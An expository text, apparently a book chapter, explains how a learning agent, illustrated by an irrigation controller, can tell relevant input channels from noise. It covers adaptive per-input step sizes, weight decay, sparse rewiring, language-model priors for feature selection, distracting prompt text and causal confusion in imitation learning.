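The constant $\alpha$ is the *step size*. With enough data, the weight on a noise channel averages zero, but each morning's error still moves it a little in a random direction, which makes the predictions worse. Mahmood (2010), in *Automatic Step-Size Adaptation in Incremental Supervised Learning*, notes that the lasting error from these movements is proportional to the step size. A smaller step size therefore reduces the error, but it also slows learning about everything else. A designer who uses one step size for 500 channels has to accept the same compromise for all of them.

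### A step size for each input

*Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) describes Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), an algorithm that gives each input its own step size and adjusts these step sizes as it learns. IDBD raises an input's step size when successive changes to its weight agree in direction, because larger steps would have moved the weight to the same value sooner. It lowers the step size when the changes keep reversing, since the weight is then overshooting or following noise.

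The learner stores two more numbers for each input: $\beta_i$, the logarithm of its step size, and $h_i$, a fading record of recent changes to its weight. After each error it computes, in this order,

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i},$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i + \max(0,\; 1-\alpha_i x_i^2)\,h_i.$$

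The product $\delta x_i$ gives the direction the latest error pushes the weight, and $h_i$ gives the direction the weight has been moving. If the two have the same sign, $\beta_i$ rises. The constant $\theta$, the *meta step size*, sets how fast $\beta_i$ changes. Because $\beta_i$ is the logarithm of the step size, the step size stays positive and changes in proportion to its current size.

The rule approximates gradient descent on the squared error, applied to the step sizes instead of the weights. Mahmood compares it to cross-validation, because the learner in effect chooses its step sizes using past examples and tests them on the next one.

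For example, in Table B, a controller that waters every morning earns 6 on dry days and 8 on rainy ones. The learner predicts how far the reward will be above or below 7. One input is a perfect rain forecast, +1 for rain and −1 for dry, and the other is noise that is +1 or −1 at random. The correct weights are 1 for the forecast and 0 for the noise. Both weights start at 0 and both step sizes start at 0.1. $\theta$ is set to 1, which is unusually large, so that the effect shows within a few days.

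On the first morning it rains and the noise input is +1. The prediction is 0, so the error is 1. Both $h_i$ are still zero, so the step sizes don't change. Both weights rise to 0.1, so the learner still treats the two inputs alike.

On the second morning it rains again, but the noise input is −1. The two weighted inputs cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 1 again. For the forecast, $\delta x_i = 1$ has the same sign as $h_i = 0.1$, so $\beta_i$ rises by 0.1 and the step size grows to $0.1 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.111$. For the noise, $\delta x_i = -1$ has the opposite sign to $h_i = 0.1$, so the step size shrinks to 0.090. The forecast's weight rises to 0.211, and the noise's weight falls to 0.010.

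The third morning is dry and the noise reads −1. The prediction is −0.22 and the error is −0.78, which pushes both weights up. The forecast's step size grows again. The noise channel's step size barely changes, because the last two changes to its weight nearly cancelled and left its $h_i$ close to zero.

| Morning | Forecast | Noise | Error | Step size, forecast | Step size, noise | Weight, forecast | Weight, noise |
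|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 1.000 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.780 | 0.129 | 0.091 | 0.311 | 0.080 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −0.769 | 0.159 | 0.086 | 0.434 | 0.014 |

After four mornings, the forecast's step size is nearly twice the noise channel's. If both step sizes had been fixed at 0.1, the forecast's weight would have reached only 0.36.

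### What a small step size means

Sutton's test task has 20 inputs. Fifteen have a correct weight of zero. The other five have weights of +1 or −1, and every 20 steps one of them changes sign. When Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) reran the task in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, IDBD was about as accurate as a learner that was told from the start which 15 weights were zero and used the best fixed step size for the other five.

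Adam and RMSProp, the standard optimisers for neural networks, did slightly worse than a single fixed step size. They also adjust each weight's step size separately, but by dividing by the typical size of $\delta x_i$. All 20 inputs vary by the same amount and share the same error, so all 20 step sizes come out the same. An engineer therefore can't count on an off-the-shelf optimiser to separate useful channels from irrelevant ones, since these two failed to do so even in this simple task.

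Mahmood interprets an input with a step size of zero as irrelevant, but also recommends small step sizes for any input whose correct weight never changes, so step sizes alone don't rank inputs by relevance. Sutton's task can't be used to distinguish irrelevance from a constant weight, because its useless inputs are exactly the ones with constant weights. Suppose rain always adds 2 to the reward, and the reward also varies for reasons the learner can't see. Once IDBD has found the forecast's weight, the remaining corrections are mostly noise, and the forecast's step size falls too. The engineer has to look at the weight as well as the step size to tell a useful forecast whose weight has settled from a useless channel.

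A weight may never settle if the learner is too simple for its task. For example, a controller with no calendar would have to keep adjusting its weight on rain, which matters more in July than in March. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver show that a learner can do better by constantly readjusting than by converging, even in an environment that doesn't change.

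### Predicting returns

An irrigation controller has to predict its return, which it won't know for days. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, gets round this by using the learner's own next estimate as part of the target. If $x'_i$ is the next reading of input $i$, the error becomes

$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_i w_i x'_i - \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The target now moves as the learner improves, even in a fixed task, so step sizes need to be able to rise as well as fall. Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2018), in *TIDBD*, adapted IDBD to this setting. Their algorithm adds an *eligibility trace* $z_i$, a fading record of each input's recent readings, which lets Thursday's penalty adjust the weights that Monday's readings used. The update to $\beta_i$ keeps its form, and the others become

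$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma\lambda z_i + x_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,z_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,\delta\,z_i + \max(0,\; 1-\alpha_i x_i z_i)\,h_i,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how long the trace lasts.

They tested TIDBD on the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. An agent first learned to reach the top in 160 steps. TIDBD then predicted that agent's returns from the car's position, its velocity and ten random numbers. The step size of a typical relevant feature grew over time, while that of a typical random one stayed close to zero.

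### Instability and the AutoStep remedy

IDBD and TIDBD can both blow up. A long run of changes in the same direction makes $h_i$ large, a large $h_i$ raises $\beta_i$ quickly, and the step size grows exponentially with $\beta_i$. To see the danger, consider what one IDBD update does to the error on the example that caused it. The error goes from $\delta$ to

$$\delta\,\Big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2\Big).$$

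If the sum is 1, the update removes the error. Above 1, the update overshoots, and above 2, it leaves a larger error than before, with the opposite sign. To prevent this, Sutton originally limited each change in $\beta_i$ to ±2 and capped the step sizes, but the designer then has to choose the cap.

The right value of $\theta$ is also hard to guess. When Degris and colleagues made the correct weights in the 20-input task ten times smaller or ten times larger, the best $\theta$ shifted by five orders of magnitude. So recording the reward in cents instead of dollars could ruin a well-tuned controller.

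Mahmood's *AutoStep* addresses both problems. It divides $\delta x_i h_i$ by a running maximum of its recent size, so the change in $\beta_i$ no longer depends on units. The maximum decays slowly, so that one freak reading doesn't hold back learning for good. AutoStep then computes

$$M = \max\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2,\; 1\Big)$$

and divides every step size by $M$, which rules out overshooting on the current example. With the same settings throughout, it worked on several artificial problems and on predicting a robot's sensor readings.

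*Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues, 2019) combined AutoStep with TIDBD and tested the result on recordings of a robot arm. In a total of 24 trials, four people had used signals from their arm muscles to make the robot arm carry balls from one side of a divided box to the other. The learner predicted the future position of the gripper. A quarter of its features, chosen at random, were noisy, switching on and off by chance. On average over the trials, every noisy feature ended with a smaller step size than every ordinary one.

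The normalised version also predicted at least as accurately as TD learning with the best fixed step size, which plain TIDBD did not do consistently. The best values of $\theta$ for the normalised version were roughly the same for the position, velocity and load of all five motors, whereas plain TIDBD needed separate tuning for each signal.

These results are encouraging, but they involve an easy kind of distractor. Random numbers are unrelated to one another and to everything else, unlike most of what a weather feed carries. The learners also made predictions without having to choose actions.

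### Newer algorithms

*Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) extends SwiftTD, a 2024 method, to choosing actions. SwiftTD gives each input its own step size, limits the size of each update, and shrinks the step sizes whenever an update would exceed that limit. Swift-Sarsa learns a separate set of weights for the value of each action.

Swift-Sarsa was tested with 30,000 and then 60,000 on-off inputs, two of which mattered. Every 50 to 70 steps, one of the two switched on, and the agent earned a reward four to six steps later if it responded with the correct action out of four. The other inputs flickered at random, at a rate that drifted. Over 300,000 steps, Swift-Sarsa came close to the best possible average reward across a wide range of settings, though it did worse with 60,000 inputs than with 30,000.

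The task suits the method because each useful input matters on its own and even random choices earn the reward a quarter of the time. Javed and Sutton also did not compare the method with any other algorithm. At one decision a day, the irrigation controller would take about 820 years to make 300,000 decisions.

IDBD has another weakness, which Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, address. It can stop changing a useless weight, but it has no way to clear it. If the weight on a noise channel happens to be 0.08 when its step size becomes tiny, it stays near 0.08 and keeps adding noise to the predictions. Their algorithm, FADE, also shrinks each weight by a fraction $\kappa_i$ at every step:

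$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\kappa_i)\,w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i.$$

FADE learns each $\kappa_i$ in much the same way as IDBD learns step sizes. In one run of Sutton's 20-input task, the useless inputs ended with decay rates of about 0.9, which erase a weight almost at once. The useful ones settled near 0.02, which gives a weight a memory of roughly 50 steps. Combining the two algorithms gave the lowest error:

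| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One fixed step size | 3.63 |
| One fixed step size and one fixed decay rate | 2.73 |
| FADE | 1.65 |
| IDBD | 1.49 |
| IDBD with one fixed decay rate | 1.30 |
| FADE and IDBD together | 1.25 |

Decay could be harmful for channels that seldom matter. For example, a storm warning might read 1 on three mornings a year and 0 otherwise. Its weight shrinks every morning, but the learner can correct the decay rate only on those three mornings, because the update for $\kappa_i$ contains the factor $x_i$. At a rate of 0.02, the weight loses more than nine-tenths of its value between one storm and the next.

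In neural networks, Ramesh and colleagues apply FADE only to the last layer, where the output is still a weighted sum. In one test, the error with FADE was 0.0073, roughly half the 0.0138 of the best standard optimiser. But the last layer's inputs are features that the network has built, so FADE does not sort the incoming channels there.

### Rewiring a network's input layer

In a deep network, each channel has hundreds of weights, one for each unit it feeds. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets the network change which connections exist. The method, Automatic Noise Filtering, starts by deleting 80 percent of the input layer's connections at random. Every 1,000 steps, it drops the weakest 5 percent of the remaining connections and adds the same number in random places. Errors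 push the weight of a connection from a noise channel in no consistent direction, so the weight tends to stay small and the method eventually drops the connection, whereas the weight of a connection from a useful channel has time to grow before the next cut.

In the main tests, Grooten and colleagues added noise channels to simulated bodies that learn to move. The largest, Humanoid, has 376 real inputs, and they added enough random ones that 90 percent of all its inputs were noise. TD3, a widely used learning algorithm, scored 817 with a fully connected network and 4,968 with filtering, which used about a quarter as many weights.

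The benefit was much smaller on HalfCheetah, which has only 17 real inputs. With the same share of noise, the scores were 9,453 without filtering and 11,086 with it. The filter also failed on Humanoid at higher noise levels. A feed with a dozen channels is closer in size to HalfCheetah than to Humanoid, and whether filtering is worthwhile there also depends on how well other remedies for noise work.

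On Humanoid, a network whose random connections never changed beat the fully connected one but fell well short of the network that kept rewiring. Some of the gain therefore came from having fewer connections to noise. In a HalfCheetah test, the noise channels matched the distribution of the real inputs. Both learners did considerably worse, but the filtered one kept a large lead.

Grooten and colleagues also shuffled all the inputs every million steps, without telling the agent, in tasks where 95 percent of the channels were noise. Scores collapsed after each shuffle, but the filtered agents recovered faster than the fully connected ones. The number of connections to useful channels fell almost to its starting level and then climbed again. The filter had never completely disconnected the noise channels, so a position that became useful after a shuffle already had some connections.

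A weather feed coming online is similar, since an input that carried no information starts to carry some. But a shuffle also breaks everything the agent relied on, which produces large errors to learn from. When a new feed arrives, the soil probe is still working, and what the agent already knows can block learning about the feed.

Methods that change a network's connections as well as its weights predate deep reinforcement learning. *Automatic Feature Selection via Neuroevolution* (Whiteson, Stone and colleagues, 2005) introduced FS-NEAT, which evolves the inputs, structure and weights of a population of networks together. In a simulated car race, it learned better and faster than the same method without input selection, and its networks used fewer inputs. FS-NEAT adds inputs as the networks evolve. *Automated Feature Selection in Neuroevolution* describes FD-NEAT, which instead starts with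 every input connected and drops the useless ones. FD-NEAT significantly outperformed FS-NEAT.

### Use is not need

A large weight shows that the learner uses a channel, but not that it needs the channel. If a satellite estimate always matches the soil probe, and both weights start at zero with the same step size, every update changes the two weights equally and each ends up with half the total. Both weights may be large, yet the owner could disconnect either instrument and lose nothing after retraining.

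The size of a weight also depends on units. Air pressure is about 100,000 in pascals and about 1 in bars, so the pascal reading needs a weight 100,000 times smaller to have the same effect. A filter that drops the smallest weights would probably drop the pascal reading first. Engineers usually avoid this by rescaling every channel to a similar range, but they have to remember to rescale the new channel too.

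When two channels are correlated but not identical, the learner can take a long time to work out which one matters. Suppose a rain forecast has a correct weight of 1, and a barometer reading, which adds nothing once the forecast is known, has a correct weight of 0. Both vary by the same amount, and their correlation is 0.7. If both weights start at zero, the learner's first step moves the barometer's weight, on average, 70 percent as far as the forecast's. The learner eventually corrects this, but the error in the difference between the two weights shrinks nearly six times more slowly than the error in their sum (1.7 ÷ 0.3). At a correlation of 0.95, it shrinks 39 times more slowly.

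Giving each input its own step size doesn't solve the problem of correlated inputs. Mahmood pictures the average error as a landscape over the possible weights, in which correlated inputs form a narrow diagonal valley. Separate step sizes can stretch or shrink a move along each axis, but they can't turn it to follow the valley. That takes a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs, which means a trillion entries for a million inputs. IDBD's derivation leaves out these interactions because it treats the effect of one input's step size on the other weights as negligible. Kearney and colleagues call this approximation fair, but it is wrong for two copies of the same channel.

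### Predicting value and changing decisions

In the four-morning example, IDBD worked as intended, raising the step size and weight of the rain forecast and keeping those of the noise low. But the rewards came from Table B, where the controller should water in any weather, so the forecast doesn't help it choose. A learner that predicts returns gives weight to any input that predicts them, including the hail warning.

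It can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a useful input. If the controller has watered on five of six mornings under Table A, rain is uncorrelated with the reward, so a single weighted sum would give the forecast a weight of zero.

Separate weights for each action, as in Swift-Sarsa, help with both mistakes. If the forecast is coded as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, and later days are ignored, its weight under Table B is 2 for both watering and skipping, so it cancels when the agent compares them. Under Table A, its weight is −2 for watering and 10 for skipping. The difference of 12 exceeds watering's advantage of 6 on a dry day, so a forecast of rain changes the choice to skipping. The engineer should compare a channel's weights across actions and check that the difference is large enough to reverse a choice. This works only if the agent has tried both actions, since Swift-Sarsa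 gives credit only to the actions the agent chose.

TD3 trains critic networks to predict value and an actor network to choose actions, and Automatic Noise Filtering rewires each separately. A hail warning helps the critics but gives the actor no reason to act differently, so connections in the actor are better evidence that a channel affects decisions. The connection counts that Grooten and colleagues plot for HalfCheetah come from critics. The choice of network hardly matters for pure noise, which helps neither kind, but an engineer who judged a weather feed by the critics' connections could end up keeping the hail warning.

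## Using prior knowledge to judge a new channel

A program that learns only from records treats the weather feed as a column of numbers. It would learn just as much, at the same speed, if the supplier had labelled the feed "channel 7". The owner of the field knows that the feed is a rain forecast, and anyone who knows what irrigation is for expects rain to matter. Some researchers therefore judge a channel by its meaning before the controller has taken any readings. A judgement made before seeing the data is called a *prior*.

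Prior knowledge is most useful when a channel rarely matters. A learner that relies on trial and error may discard a storm warning before the first storm, but a person can work out what the warning is for from what they already know.

A language model can vet thousands of channels, which people can't easily do. Its training text describes how rain, soil and crops affect one another, so it can often predict from a channel's name whether the channel is likely to matter.

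### Selecting variables by name

In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models the names of the available variables and a description of what to predict, such as heart failure. Depending on the method, the model scored each variable from 0 to 1 in a separate query, ranked the whole list, or picked one variable at a time. With the last method, they told the model after each pick how well a predictor trained on its picks was doing. They then trained an ordinary predictor on the chosen variables.

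The tests covered 14 small datasets, with roughly 10 to 70 variables each, and seven large ones with about 3,000. GPT-4's choices of variables were often about as good as those of LASSO, which had access to the training data. Four of the small datasets were released after the models' training text ended, so the models could not have memorised them. On one of these, about YouTube, GPT-4's scores led to better predictions than the best data-driven method. On another of these, about basketball, the smallest model, a version of Llama-2, did little better than chance.

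With GPT-4, scoring variables one at a time worked about as well as the other two methods. But scoring each name separately doesn't detect duplicates, so both the soil probe and its satellite copy would get high scores. Jeong and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which data to collect, as the field's owner might do before paying for a feed.

These questions were about prediction, and a hail warning would do well on them. But an engineer choosing inputs for a controller should ask whether a reading could change the decision to water.

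### Language-guided abstraction

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, asked a language model what a robot needs to see for a given task. Their method has three steps:

1. A program turns the camera image into a list of objects and their colours or textures.
2. A language model reads the user's request and answers yes or no to whether each kind of object or colour matters.
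3. A program blanks out everything else in the image, and the robot's policy learns from what remains.

The main tests used a simulated robot arm, 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. Some requests took common sense to interpret, such as fetching "something to drink water out of". In another task, the robot had to sweep a block without touching a pan. The pan matters to this task even though the robot shouldn't touch it, much as rain matters to a controller that can't affect it.

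The robot learned by imitating between 10 and 50 demonstrations, without rewards. Across 13 scenarios, policies trained on GPT-4's selections succeeded more often on average than policies trained on the whole image and the request, whatever the number of demonstrations. Eighteen volunteers also selected features by hand. Their selections led to similar success rates, but making them took significantly longer than checking and correcting GPT-4's.

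The method can only select features that someone can put into words. Peng and colleagues say that relative position, for example, may be hard to describe. When they tried the method on a real robot, most failures occurred because a captioning program couldn't describe an object it had detected.

A yes-or-no filter also makes mistakes permanent. If the language model wrongly drops an object, the policy never gets it as input, and more demonstrations won't help. Peng and colleagues also tested a more cautious version that gives the policy both the filtered image and the original. When they changed the colours or added distracting objects, both versions did better than a policy trained on the original image alone.

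### Choosing among thousands of tools

Agents built on language models face a similar choice when they can use outside tools such as databases, search engines and weather services. *MagicSelector* (2026) tests tool selection on one collection of 16,464 interfaces and another of about 44,000 tools. Trying them all would be impractical, so an agent has to choose largely from their descriptions.

Reading the descriptions itself uses many tokens (words or pieces of words). *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) discusses a set-up in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, although a typical task needs only three to five tools. Choosing the wrong tool is among the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names.

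The agent must also decide whether to consult a tool at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can predict whether a model needs a tool for a task from the model's internal activity before it writes anything. Using the prediction to steer the model reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. The models evidently weren't fully using the information they had about when a call was worthwhile.

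### When a name is a poor guide

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) report less encouraging results than Jeong and colleagues. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, they gave language models the variables' names and summary statistics, then compared the models' selections with those of standard statistical methods on six datasets. The statistical methods generally did better, even when both kept about the same number of variables.

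The variables' names carried information. Memar and colleagues measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On records of Parkinson's patients, the variables a small model chose gave an $R^2$ of 0.296 when it was given anonymous labels and 0.712 when it was given the real names. The useful variables were available in both cases, but the model often missed them without their names.

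Shuffling the names had the opposite effect. On house prices, $R^2$ fell from 0.886 with the true names to 0.542 with the names attached to the wrong columns. The model still selected many of the same names, but none of the same columns. The owner's feed could fail in this way if the supplier connected it to a weather station on another continent and still called it "local rain".

A plausible variable name can be a poor guide even when it is correct. In a dataset on students' performance, the variables the small model chose gave an $R^2$ of −0.039, slightly worse than guessing the average. Using all 30 variables gave 0.305, so the model had left out variables needed for a useful prediction. A larger model's choices gave 0.258, but it kept about twice as large a share of the variables across the six datasets. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are better evidence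 of the risks of relying on names than of how often a current model would make such mistakes.

Even an agent that understood the word "rain" perfectly could not tell from the feed's name whether the forecast is worth having. The feed has the same name in Table A, where it is valuable, and in Table B, where it is worthless. The name also doesn't show how accurate the forecast is.

### Irrelevant text in the prompt

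A language model can also be the controller, with every channel's reading put into its prompt each morning. It then has to ignore the useless readings every time, which language models don't do reliably.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an added passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage, typically only 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate overall but lost about as much. Their accuracy fell from 66.5 to 55.1 percent, compared with a fall from 44.3 to 30.4 percent for models with no reasoning mode. The loss was largest on the problems the models had rated as easy.

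Meaningless text does less harm on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test, but its accuracy on individual questions changed more, rising on some and falling on others. On the tenth of questions where the filler did the most harm, accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and up to 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3. The affected questions differed from model to model, so an engineer couldn't predict them from the questions alone. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and allowing more reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

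The two experiments used different questions, so they don't prove that plausible distractors are worse than nonsense. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports that conclusion more directly, because accuracy fell as the distracting text became more similar to the question. If the same holds for sensors, barometer readings that don't improve the forecast would distract a language-model controller more than random numbers would.

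Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced part of the effect inside five older open models. Putting "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany's capital lowered a model's score for "Berlin". Much of the harm involved a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. Blocking about ten of them from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy on average and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text.

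These results favour asking the language model about each channel once, using a short description, and leaving the daily decisions to an ordinary learner. The model's answer can still be wrong, so the learner needs a way to override it.

### A prior as a starting probability

Bayes' rule combines a prior with the result of a test. Suppose the owner gives the rain forecast a 90 percent chance of mattering and the temperature in a distant city a 2 percent chance. Each channel then passes a test that a channel that matters is five times as likely to pass as one that doesn't. Passing multiplies the odds that a channel matters by five, so the forecast's chance rises to 98 percent and the distant temperature's to only 9 percent. A low prior therefore guards against accepting channels that pass by luck, as some will when an engineer tests hundreds.

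Prior knowledge also keeps the agent from dropping the storm warning. A month without storms is equally likely whether or not the warning matters, so it leaves the prior unchanged. A rule that drops every channel without proven benefit would have removed the warning.

Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, built this idea into a statistical method called spike-and-slab regression. The method gives each variable $j$ a starting probability $\theta_j$ of having any effect, and then updates it from the data. A language model that hasn't seen the data scores each variable's importance from 1 to 5, and the score $w_j$ sets the probability:

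$$\theta_j = s\,\frac{w_j^{\eta}}{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k^{\eta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of variables, $s$ is the average starting probability and $\eta$ controls how strongly the scores affect the starting probabilities. Suppose four channels score 5, 3, 1 and 1, and $s$ is 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, their starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12. With $\eta = 0$, all four are 0.3 and the scores have no influence. The method learns $\eta$ from the data, starting with a 50 percent chance that $\eta$ is zero. In simulations with random scores, the method did about as well as it did without scores.

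Skinner and colleagues also used GPT-5.2's scores to predict kidney injury after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 variables per patient. The scores reduced the prediction error of spike-and-slab regression in all five groups, by 5 percent on average. With the scores, the method also selected blood transfusion during surgery, a known risk factor that it otherwise missed. But when the researchers asked the language model for the probabilities and used them directly, the error rose in all five groups, in one by about half. With a related method that relies less on starting probabilities, the scores made little difference in most groups. In one group, the benefit of the scores tended to grow as the researchers reduced the number of patients, as one would expect of a prior.

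In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) introduced *Statsformer*, a method for deciding how far to trust a language model's scores. It trains several standard predictors at different levels of trust in those scores, always including zero, then combines them according to how well they predict records they weren't trained on. Under certain conditions, the result is at most slightly worse than the best weighted combination of the predictors, and the amount by which it can fall short shrinks with more data.

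On a leukaemia dataset with 189 records and 1,000 variables, the scores cut the error rate by 26 percent. On another dataset, they made no difference on average. When the researchers inverted the scores, giving the least relevant variables the highest scores, accuracy fell to about that of the same method without scores. Larger and newer language models tended to produce more useful scores.

Held-out data can't directly confirm a prior about storms if they contain no storms, but Skinner and colleagues' method uses a single $\eta$ for all variables. If the language model's scores are accurate for rain and soil moisture, $\eta$ is likely to stay above zero, which also keeps the storm warning's starting probability high. This is reasonable as long as the model's scores are about as reliable for storms as for rain.

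The controller must also choose how to respond to the warning. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes asking a language model for the likely size and uncertainty of each effect, with a justification for every number. With such a prior, the controller could skip watering before its first storm.

A wrong prior also takes longer to correct when the relevant events are rare. Suppose the language model estimates that skipping beats watering by 6 on a storm morning, with a standard deviation of 3. In this field, storms bring wind but little rain, so watering is actually better by 4. A neighbouring plot always does the opposite, so each storm gives the controller one estimate of the difference, with a standard deviation of 6. If those estimates average out at the true value, the controller's combined estimate still favours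 skipping by 1.7 after three storms and reaches zero only after six, which takes two years at three storms a year.

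## Whether passive data can show relevance or the agent must experiment

A neighbouring plot that always gets the opposite of the controller's treatment amounts to a small experiment, but most records contain no such comparison. They describe what happened under one person's habits or one program's policy, and a channel can correlate with that behaviour without mattering to the task.

### An extra input that makes an imitator worse

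*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. Only one network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts more than an instant, so whenever the light is on, the driver is probably still braking. This network learns to brake when it sees the light and ignores a pedestrian in the road. It predicts the driver's actions well on recordings, but when it drives, it fails to start braking, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. The other network drives better, even though it has less information.

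The valve light could cause the same harm in the field. Suppose a program learns to irrigate by copying a farmer, who waters every day through a dry spell and then stops for several days. The light shows whether the farmer watered yesterday, which on most days predicts whether the farmer will water today. If the program relies on the light when it takes over, it will repeat its own first action forever.

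De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion. In the recordings, the pedestrian and the light both accompany braking, so a network can predict braking well from either. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates when to brake.

De Haan and colleagues use the car as an illustration, but they also ran experiments in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. These imitators either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as imitators without the input or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra input was better at predicting expert actions it hadn't trained on, but it scored lower when it played. An earlier driving study that they cite found the same pattern in a realistic simulated city. A network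 that saw the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one that didn't, but it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). An engineer who chose between the networks by their accuracy on held-out recordings, as is usual, would have picked the one that performed worse in both cases.

The remedy is to let the imitator act. De Haan and colleagues train a single network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it can act on any subset. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, too many to try them all, so the program picks one, runs the task once with it and records the total reward. A linear regression on these totals estimates how much each input helps, and the program uses the estimates to pick later subsets. In the two control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to find the inputs that influenced the expert. In a variant, the program asks the expert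 what to do in situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement. This also worked in the control tasks, but not in the Atari games.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that only requires control over the state in which each run starts, without rewards or an expert to question. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. An owner could start a trial with wet or dry soil, but couldn't choose rain or sunshine.

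Like programs that learn by imitation, programs that learn a reward function from people's preferences can confuse causes with correlates. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes robot experiments in which this happened even when the programs learned from large numbers of preferences between pairs of behaviours.

### Randomising actions to find what the agent controls

An agent can also experiment before it starts to learn its task. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, propose a method called Interventional Boundary Discovery, or IBD, which looks for the channels that an agent's actions can change:

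1. The agent completes 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple probe policy, whose actions rise and fall in waves and respond weakly to the state.
2. It completes 80 more runs from the same starting conditions, drawing every action at random.
3. For each run and each channel $i$, a program computes the average size of the change over $h$ steps, for $h$ = 1, 5 and 10:

$$\Delta_i^h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=0}^{K-1} \big|\,o^{(i)}_{(r+1)h} - o^{(i)}_{rh}\,\big|,$$

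where $o^{(i)}_t$ is the channel's reading at step $t$ and $K$ is the number of $h$-step intervals in the run.

4. A Welch t-test, which judges whether two samples have different means, compares the 80 averages from one batch with the 80 from the other. The program takes the smallest of the three p-values for each channel and multiplies it by three, to allow for having had three chances.
5. The program corrects for the number of channels and keeps those that still pass.

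The last step matters when there are many channels. If 50 of 56 are irrelevant, an uncorrected test at the 5 percent level would let two or three through by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the channels from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05k/56$, and keeps the first $k$ channels. This holds the false discovery rate to 5 percent under standard conditions.

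Liu and colleagues use a small linear model to show why passive records can't replace the random batch:

$$a = C + \xi, \qquad s' = \beta a + \eta, \qquad d = C + \varepsilon.$$

All the terms on the right are normally distributed, and $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent noise. For the field, let $C$ be the heat of the day, $a$ the amount of water an old controller gave, $s'$ the next morning's soil moisture and $d$ a thermometer reading. The model leaves out the drying effect of heat. The old controller gave more water on hot days, so $C$ is a confounder that makes the thermometer reading and the amount of water rise together.

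Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for $C$, 0.5 for $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$, and 2 for $\eta$. The amount of water correlates at 0.8 with the thermometer but only 0.49 with the soil moisture it helps to determine. A program that ranks channels by how strongly they correlate with the action will put the thermometer first, and more data will only make that ranking more certain. If the controller instead draws the amount of water at random, with the same spread, the correlation with the thermometer drops to zero and the correlation with soil moisture stays at 0.49.

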